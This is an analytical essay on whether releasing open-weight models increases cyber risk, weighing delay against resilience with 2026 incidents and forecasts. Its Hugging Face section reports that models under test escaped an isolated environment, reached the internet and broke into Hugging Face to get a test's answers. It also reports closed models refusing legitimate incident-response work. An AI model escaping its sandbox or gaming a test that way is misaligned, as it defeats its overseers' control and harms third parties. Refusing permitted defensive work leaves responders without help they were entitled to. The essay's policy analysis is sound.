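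Epoch AI's estimate, published in October, uses a single score instead of matched tasks. The score comes from a hacking version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Barry puts GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on that scale, where the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. This does not show that the lag has grown since July, because Epoch AI used different tests and a different model. On its general index, Epoch AI found an average lag of only four months since January 2026, so open models seem to be further behind in hacking than in other work. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from two months later in hacking.

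Lyptus Research measured the length of hacking tasks that AI models can do by how long a person would need for them. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that this length has been doubling every 5.7 months and that open models trail closed ones by 5.7 months. If both figures hold, the best open model can at any time handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can. The closed models in the study managed tasks of roughly three hours, so open ones would have managed tasks of about an hour and a half.

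All these estimates could be off by months. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared public and private tests and found that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that the gap may be overstated, because some companies that host open models run them badly and make them look weaker. This could have affected UK AISI's results, since it did not use the developers' own services for the open models it tested. Open and closed models with similar average scores can also differ on harder tasks. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, more than any other open model Irregular had tested but fewer than the leading closed models.

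### If the same ability will soon be public anyway

A lag this short supports a popular argument for openness. If an equally capable open model will appear within months whatever one developer does, withholding a model changes little for attackers, and it leaves defenders who can't get access to closed models without those capabilities in the meantime. This argument applies premise 1 of the cyber precedent to whole models. Nathan Lambert, who saw the alarm of 2026 as a repeat of the GPT-2 episode, called GLM-5.3 another step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong hacking ability.

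On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). The models returned on 1 July. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to its subscribers the day after the order and published the weights on 16 June. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) reports that the company built its announcement around the withdrawal. Customers had just seen closed models withdrawn for reasons unrelated to quality, and no government could withdraw a copy on their own computers. TensorFeed cautions that the withdrawal and the release were not strictly connected, but expected people to read them together.

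The episode shows that a government can recall a closed model overnight but not an open one. It is much weaker evidence that the recall was pointless. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was no substitute for the withdrawn models, since CAISI rated its hacking ability below that of Opus 4.8, which was already on public sale. Even GLM-5.3, which came out eleven weeks after the order, scored 54.4% on ExploitBench by Z.ai's own measurements, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

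Applying the same check to GLM-5.3 means asking what else an attacker could have downloaded on 28 August. Kimi K3 was about as capable in general, but it had finished no exploits on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.3 had finished some. On Z.ai's figures for ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks in two hours and Kimi K3 solved 36. So the release probably gave attackers something that no other open model offered at the time. The next strong candidate, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was due in early November. If it turns out to be as good at building exploits, Z.ai could have given defenders about ten more weeks by waiting. That is a modest gain, but according to the earlier table, it is about the time needed to get a finished patch onto most Microsoft systems.

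The lag may also depend on how closed developers release their models. The security company Graphistry suspects that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 partly on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, a technique called distillation. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment, according to *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). If Graphistry is right, selling a closed model to the public helps open models catch up, and restricting access might slow them down. But GLM-5.3 caught up on ExploitBench with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had never put on general sale, so restricting access would not stop them.

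### A rule for the whole field

Shevlane and Dafoe object to the reasoning itself and to the excuse that a publication adds only a little to what is already available. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Suppose that five developers have equally capable models, and each expects the other four to publish within a month. Each concludes that its own release hardly matters, so all five publish at once. Their predictions about each other were correct, but attackers got the model six months earlier than if all five had waited six months. Such decisions also affect the measured lag between closed and open models. Open models now arrive 4 to 7 months after their closed equivalents. If every open developer held its weights for another six months, the lag would be 10 to 13 months, by which time the table shows that most Microsoft systems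 are patched.

Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against judging a release by its effect on the most capable attackers. A government with its own AI researchers may lose nothing when a model stays closed, but many other attackers lack the talent and computing power to build one. A common delay would mainly hold back that larger group, including the operators who used cheap open models against schools.

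The strongest reply is that nobody can make the whole field follow a rule. The US order applied to Anthropic but not to developers in other countries. Zhang notes that governments have called restricting open releases one of the strongest safeguards available, but have no clear procedure for doing it. Zhang also notes that competition between companies and countries discourages any one developer from holding back. A developer that waits alone loses customers and gives defenders extra time only until the next release. Asking what everyone should do is a good test of a principle, but it doesn't tell a single company what to do when it expects the others not to follow that principle.

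Companies do copy one another, however. Z.ai's launch borrowed so much from Anthropic's that Wagner called it "a kind of 'Project Glasswing' with Chinese characteristics". The two companies disagree about whether the weights should ever be public, but both now give defenders a head start. A shared rule could build on that by replacing permanent restriction with open release after a fixed notice period. To cover ordinary software, the period would have to last months, and every developer near the frontier would have to follow it, because the first equally capable open release would end the delay for all of them.

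## Who gains from open models: the replies and the record so far

People who argue for delay see a new model mainly as a danger that defenders need time to prepare for. Advocates of openness reply that defenders need the model too, because it can do for them whatever it can do for an attacker. They can accept that a model does not expire the way an exploit does. Their case starts from premises 1 and 2 of the cyber precedent, that attackers will get much of the capability anyway and that defenders can use it at least as well.

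### Saxe's case for spreading the tools

Joshua Saxe, who compared the alarm over Mythos with earlier alarms over Metasploit and fuzzers, gives the fullest version of this reply in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026). He argues that the outcome depends on "who adopts the capabilities in what way and how fast". He expects defenders to do well because they far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, control the software and networks under attack, and can check new software with AI before releasing it.

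Checking before release is the most convincing of these advantages, though it comes too late for old code. The advantage in numbers is real where one defender's work helps many others, as when Mozilla repairs Firefox and everyone who installs the update benefits. It is much smaller when the weakness is a reused password at one school, because security engineers elsewhere have no access to that school's network. Computing power matters for an exhaustive search of a large program, but an attack run with a cheap model costs about a dollar, so a lack of computing power hardly restrains someone who goes after small targets. Control of the code is an advantage for the software's maker, but most organisations run programs they cannot change.

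Saxe also expects defenders to adopt AI quickly because they are already losing. He writes that a skilled, well-funded team can break into any organisation it wants with traditional methods, so it has less to gain from AI. He adds that criminals have for several years had AI tools for deceiving people, without transforming their operations. This may be right about the most capable attackers, but it is less reassuring about the cheap attacks on minor targets that became common in autumn 2026, since skilled teams had rarely bothered with those targets.

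In June Saxe had called GLM-5.2 "the real security emergency". He thought attackers had limited their use of closed models because the developers' records could expose them. GLM-5.2 removed that risk, because a group could run it privately on eight high-end chips. He expected a black market to develop for access to open-weight models, like those for malware and stolen passwords. He also expected attackers to have their own breakthrough in automation, probably before the end of the year.

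The two articles are compatible because Saxe mainly opposes restricting closed models. If open weights have already given attackers a private tool, keeping Mythos from defenders only leaves them less able to defend against it. He wants companies to offer their best closed models widely, watch for abuse and cut off abusers.

He also wants American companies to publish stronger open weights, but for a different reason. He fears a world in which Chinese models do 80% of the AI work in democracies and run commands on their servers. The 80% is a thought experiment, and he cites no case in which a Chinese open-weight model sabotaged its user. He concedes that American releases "can of course give attackers more capability in the shadows", but thinks dependence on China is far worse. His argument for open weights therefore rests mainly on avoiding that dependence rather than on the cyber precedent.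 Someone who worries less about Chinese models could accept nearly everything else he says and still prefer closed models that are widely available and closely monitored.

### Resilience and nonproliferation

Kapoor and Narayanan support a similar policy for different reasons. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare nonproliferation, which tries to keep a dangerous capability out of most people's hands, with resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It worked as well as it did partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and AI has no comparable bottleneck. They argue that a government serious about enforcing nonproliferation would have to restrict open weights and even paid access to closed models,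 and would want more such powers with each new technology.

They give encryption as a precedent. The US government once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Society responded to internet worms by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and getting better at patching, rather than by restricting access to computers. These measures helped wherever an attack came from. Nonproliferation, by contrast, fails everywhere at once if somebody finds a much cheaper way to train models.

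Kapoor and Narayanan do not claim that resilience will come by itself. They have argued elsewhere that AI will change work slowly because organisations take years to adopt it, but they point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, and they think Project Glasswing is not enough for these institutions. They propose funding AI-assisted test attacks on them and rewards for people who report flaws in the software the institutions use.

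They also acknowledge that resilience needs many agencies and institutions to act together, which they think the US federal government is bad at. The only federal action they mention on coordinating against cyber risks is a letter in which members of Congress recommended steps to take.

Delay and resilience are less opposed than the essay makes them seem. A few months' delay achieves little unless somebody uses it to repair systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this when they write that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. The two sides disagree mainly about the hospital that is still unprotected when the next model comes out. Resilience is the better long-term answer for that hospital, but judging by the essay's own account of government, it may arrive very late.

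### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts GLM-5.3's weights and many other open models, gave advocates of openness their best example. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, with their usual refusals reduced. fdaudens recounts in *The Attack, the Defender and the Same AI Capability* that the models found an unknown flaw in a service inside the supposedly isolated test environment and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold information about the test and broke in to look for it. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that they reached the database that held the answers. Bloomberg reported that this took hours and would have taken a skilled person weeks.

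SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that the attack took place on the weekend of 11 July and that Hugging Face's own AI-based monitoring caught it. The security team then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, but the developers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says such safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

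The team switched to GLM-5.2, running on the company's own machines, and used it to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. The Stack quotes the company as saying that it also benefited from keeping the attack data inside its own systems. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face fixed the flaw, removed the intruder and improved its detection.

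Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, considered the episode a reversal of what closed developers had told the public. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, he writes that a closed model carried out the attack, other closed models refused to help respond to it, and an open model helped. Another DeepLearning.AI letter, *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, describes a second case, in which Fable 5's safeguards flagged a team's request to scan its own software for flaws. More broadly, the programmer antirez expects the first serious AI incident to happen inside a leading company while it tests a new model, and he ranks open weights as the mildest of AI's risks.

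The intrusion is good evidence that a general model can serve defenders, and that closed services can fail them when they most need help. But it supports a narrower claim than Ng's. Hugging Face had already detected the attack when it turned to GLM-5.2, and it used the model to read and sort records. The model was a sensible choice, since Axios had reported in June that it performed about as well as leading US models in two outside evaluations of security investigation and flaw finding. But reading records does not require a model that can build exploits. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score at building exploits two months later, and the Hugging Face case does not show that defenders needed the increase.

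### Whether vetted access would have been enough

Closed developers could answer that they should give defenders vetted access. Under a programme such as Project Glasswing, the developer checks who a customer is and then lets the customer do security work that it blocks for others. Hugging Face would have needed such a programme to provide a model that would read attack records, permission to use it that same weekend, and a way to keep the records private.

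Vetting can give the company a model that won't refuse its requests, but only in time if the company enrolled before the attack or the developer approves applicants within hours. A large AI company could reasonably have enrolled in advance. fdaudens, who worked at Hugging Face until 2025, asks who would qualify for these programmes, how quickly they would get in, and what would happen to everyone left out. Those are fair questions about a scheme that began with about 50 partners.

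Privacy is the harder requirement, because even a helpful developer receives a copy of whatever the customer sends. Aybars Tuncdogan, in a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, considers this a national-security problem when the material is the source code or system plans of a power grid or a defence supplier. He also warns that access can change with a developer's prices and safety rules, or with another government's export controls. The US order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June would have cut off any British hospital that depended on them, for reasons unrelated to Britain. Tuncdogan recommends the best closed models for ordinary work, locally run models for the most sensitive work, and a platform that can switch between them.

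Vetted access, arranged beforehand, would probably have met Hugging Face's need for analysis but not its wish to keep the data on its own systems. Banks, hospitals and governments often share that wish, so there is a real defensive case for having some capable open-weight models. However, Hugging Face had the hardware to run a very large model and the staff to interpret the results, and most of the organisations at greatest risk do not. A school would need somebody to provide the analysis as a service, and the provider could use an open or a closed model.

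### Organisations that adopt defences late

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) doubt that most organisations will adopt AI defences in time. They call companies with old software, few security staff and slow patching "trailing-edge organizations". In a UK government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and 19% had given staff any security training in the previous year.

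Murphy and Stone think this neglect may have been a rational gamble while skilled attackers were too scarce to bother with minor targets. If thieves took a company's customer data, the customers bore much of the loss. Companies usually spend heavily on security only after a successful attack. This is a serious problem for Saxe's claim that defenders are motivated because they are losing. Even if defenders as a group are losing, a company that has never noticed an attack feels no pressure to change.

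Murphy and Stone argue that the scaling models have the same gap, because the models assume that defenders respond to danger by investing more. Extra searching helps a defender only if somebody acts on the results, and most of Anthropic's reports to open-source projects still had no confirmed patch in late May. Murphy and Stone also argue that even a company that catches up with today's best defenders may have aimed too low, because attackers will be faster by then.

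A simple sum shows how much depends on adoption. Suppose that before a model's release every organisation has a 10% chance of a serious break-in each year. Afterwards attackers use the model, and the chance becomes 30% for organisations that do not use it for defence and 5% for those that do. If a share *a* of organisations adopt it,

average chance after release = 5% × a + 30% × (1 − a)

The average returns to 10% when *a* is 0.8, so more than four in five organisations have to adopt the model for the release to make the average one safer. Among British businesses, 32% have a two-week update policy. If the same share of organisations adopted the model, the average chance would be 22%. Even at the break-even point, the fifth of organisations that do not adopt the model face three times their old risk.

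These percentages are invented, and two things could make the result less bleak. First, when the maker of a popular program uses the model and sends out automatic updates, it protects even customers who have never heard of the model, so a few makers can protect many organisations. Second, if attackers would have had an equally good model within weeks anyway, the rise to 30% would happen whatever this developer did, and releasing the model would mostly help defenders. This second point repeats premise 1, and it is stronger the sooner the next open model arrives.

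### Lambert's claim and the October disclosures

After GLM-5.3's weights came out on 28 August 2026, both sides could check their expectations. On 6 October Nathan Lambert wrote that an open-weight Mythos in April "would've been fine". He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached the level that had made Mythos Preview so alarming, and that there was little public sign of change more than a month later. He still expected a clear increase in security incidents, but one that looked like an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk.

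The weeks that followed were so bad for software security that people began to call them "Black October". On 12 October GitLab, which makes a platform where programmers store and manage code, released fixes for 24 flaws. One had the maximum severity score of 10, according to Smith's *GitLab Fixes CVSS 10 Flaw in CI/CD Regex Engine* (2026). GitLab had already updated its own website, so people who used it there were safe, but everyone who ran the software on their own servers had to install the fixes. About ten days later they had to install another fix for a second flaw. The first round of fixes did not cover it, according to eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026).

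PHP2Shell, the pair of flaws in PHP, became public between the two GitLab releases. Silcock's *Is this the new cyber normal?* (2026) reports that two security companies, Calif and Wiz, had found the flaws with the closed models GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026) relays a narrower claim from OpenAI, that Calif used OpenAI's model to find one of the two.

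Human auditors had already reported one of these flaws in 2024. Silcock explains that the PHP Foundation had more urgent problems, could not agree on a fix, and did not know of anyone who could turn the weakness into an attack, so it set the report aside. Language models are good at turning weaknesses into attacks. Many projects have old reports they set aside as theoretical, and each is now a possible starting point for an exploit. The PHP flaw was still unfixed two years after it was found, which makes it a clear example of the gap between finding and fixing flaws that worries Murphy and Stone.

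The disclosure itself also went wrong. The PHP team had planned to publish the patch on 22 October, but after details leaked it gave public notice on 20 October and made an emergency release a day later (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). The PHP Foundation complained that Calif had let out a video of the exploit at work and that the software company Chainguard had shipped fixed versions six hours early. Chainguard's Dan Lorenc apologised. More worryingly, he reported, in an account reproduced in Mowshowitz's *The Hackening* (2026), that one of the discoverers had told Chainguard only that something was coming, and its staff found the same flaw that night with a leading model and a one-line instruction. Silcock now assumes that an exploit may be in circulation from the moment a project announces a security patch.

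Many website owners took their sites offline and waited. The message board 4chan stopped accepting posts, and the Something Awful forums closed. EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted PHP Research Uncovers Flaws as Maintainers Triage Reports* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, told organisations to find their PHP systems and patch them immediately. Attackers targeted the Internet Archive, a digital library, soon after the announcement. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, wrote that staff used Claude to write fixes for the Archive's older versions of PHP and ran simulated attacks with models on their own machines. He wrote that the site was soon back. Like Hugging Face, the Archive used local models for work that closed services often refuse.

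Lambert (2026) returned to his claim on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He largely stands by it, but admits to being nervous about it and reminds readers that he is not a security expert. He still believes that the large number of flaws has not caused public infrastructure to collapse. He argues that several conditions must be met before a flaw does harm. With Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, for example, an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page that carries it. He reads reports of exhausted incident-response teams as a sign that the system is working.

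He mainly withdrew the word "fine". He now expects a costly, forced change in how the industry handles software, and thinks "fine" understates it for anyone who was not already expecting a rough period. He also gives more credit to those in AI safety who had soberly predicted an era of instability. The revision is reasonable, but his point about Firefox proves less than he suggests. The agents that attacked PaperCut servers put the steps together in under four hours, without needing anyone to visit a page.

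### Flaws disclosed, attacks attempted and harm done

The events of 2026 are evidence of different things, but people on both sides cite them as if they were all alike. A disclosed flaw is a danger that somebody has found, often in time to prevent harm. An attempted attack shows that somebody wants to exploit a flaw. Only a successful attack, or the burden of avoiding one, is harm. The events also differ in which models people used.

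| Event in 2026 | What happened | Known harm | Models involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Agents under test broke in | Access to internal datasets and credentials | Closed models attacked; GLM-5.2 helped to investigate |
| ARTEX attacks, from August | Agents attacked banks, hospitals and others | Theft of about 67,000 people's data, among other losses | Mostly DeepSeek's open-weight Flash models |
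| PaperCut, from late August | Attackers used two flaws, later with AI agents | 395 organisations compromised by the agents | A cheap open-weight model |
| Firefox, September and October | Epoch AI tested attacks on six versions | None, because it was an experiment | GLM-5.3 |
| GitLab, October | The company fixed two flaws of maximum severity | Two urgent updates for everyone running their own copy | Not established |
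| PHP2Shell, October | More than 50,000 attempted attacks by 26 October | Websites offline; the 35 successes one researcher captured were all on decoys | Closed models helped to find the flaws; attackers' models unknown |
| Binance, October | Theft from a cryptocurrency exchange | Reportedly billions of dollars | Not established |

Black October is therefore poor evidence about open weights. Researchers using closed models set off its best-known emergency, and they were trying to get the flaws fixed. The largest loss, at Binance, has no established link to an open-weight model. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) ranks it as the biggest cryptocurrency theft so far, but Lambert points out that cryptocurrency exchanges have suffered large thefts for years. Fast attacks on newly disclosed flaws were not new either. *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) describes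 an attack on another GitLab flaw that was under way by 20 August, eight days before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

Only the ARTEX and PaperCut attacks have a known link to open-weight models, and they did real damage. The models behind them were cheap, and the only one the FBI names is DeepSeek's Flash. No serious attack in the table involved GLM-5.3, so withholding it would probably not have prevented any of the known harm. This weakens the case of critics who concentrate on the strongest open model, but the damage linked to weaker models also contradicts the claim that open models have done no harm.

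The table very likely leaves out attacks that used open weights, because developers have no records of how a model is used when attackers run it on their own machines. GLM-5.3's absence from the public record is therefore weaker evidence that attackers have not used it than a closed model's absence would be.

### What each side predicted

The gloomiest forecasts date from April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Lambert collected several of them. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said that if the model fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states "it would be an actual disaster". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI risk, wrote that it would give attackers unknown flaws in practically all software and that "it would be chaos". Anthropic was more cautious, saying that the fallout if such abilities spread "could be severe".

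Nothing on the scale of Wiblin's disaster was visible by the end of October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, acknowledged on 29 October that well-meaning researchers had carried out most of the important hacks so far and that there had been no major damage, but added that "we are playing on borrowed time". The quiet is only weak evidence for Lambert's view. If GLM-5.3 caused disasters at random, once a year on average, the chance of seeing none in the 39 days before Lambert's first post was 90%. By 30 October, after 63 days, it was still 84%. Disasters would have to come about 17 times a year to make 63 quiet days less than 5% likely, so two quiet months cannot rule out a yearly disaster. Attackers also need time to build tools around a new model, so the first weeks ought to be the quietest.

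The quiet autumn is even weaker evidence about April, the subject of Lambert's claim. GLM-5.3 came out almost five months after Mythos Preview, and Mozilla and other Glasswing partners used that time to repair their products. An open-weight Mythos in April would have reached attackers before any of those repairs. Open-source projects were slower to make repairs, so the head start may have mattered less than Anthropic hoped. Even so, the autumn shows only what happened when a strong open model came out after defenders had had time to prepare.

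Lambert also wrote in a spring Interconnects piece that he did not expect an open-weights Mythos in 2026, but by October he was describing GLM-5.3 as the model that had crossed the threshold. Open models advanced faster than one of their best-informed supporters expected, which should make people cautious about plans that rely on a long gap. Tom Uren had drawn the opposite policy lesson from the same speed in June. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) reads the warning from the Five Eyes security agencies as an admission that nobody can now limit these abilities to well-meaning users.

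Saxe's forecasts have held up better. He wrote in July that attackers were mostly using AI to do familiar things more efficiently and that there had been no sudden crisis, which was true at the time. He had also predicted that attackers would automate whole operations before the end of the year, and ARTEX fits that description. Part of the market he expected has appeared publicly. The notes to an October podcast, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), link to companies that rent out open-weight models with the refusals removed.

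Kapoor and Narayanan made the least dramatic prediction, that the transition would be rough and poorly defended institutions would suffer most. Half of the 395 organisations in the PaperCut campaign were schools.
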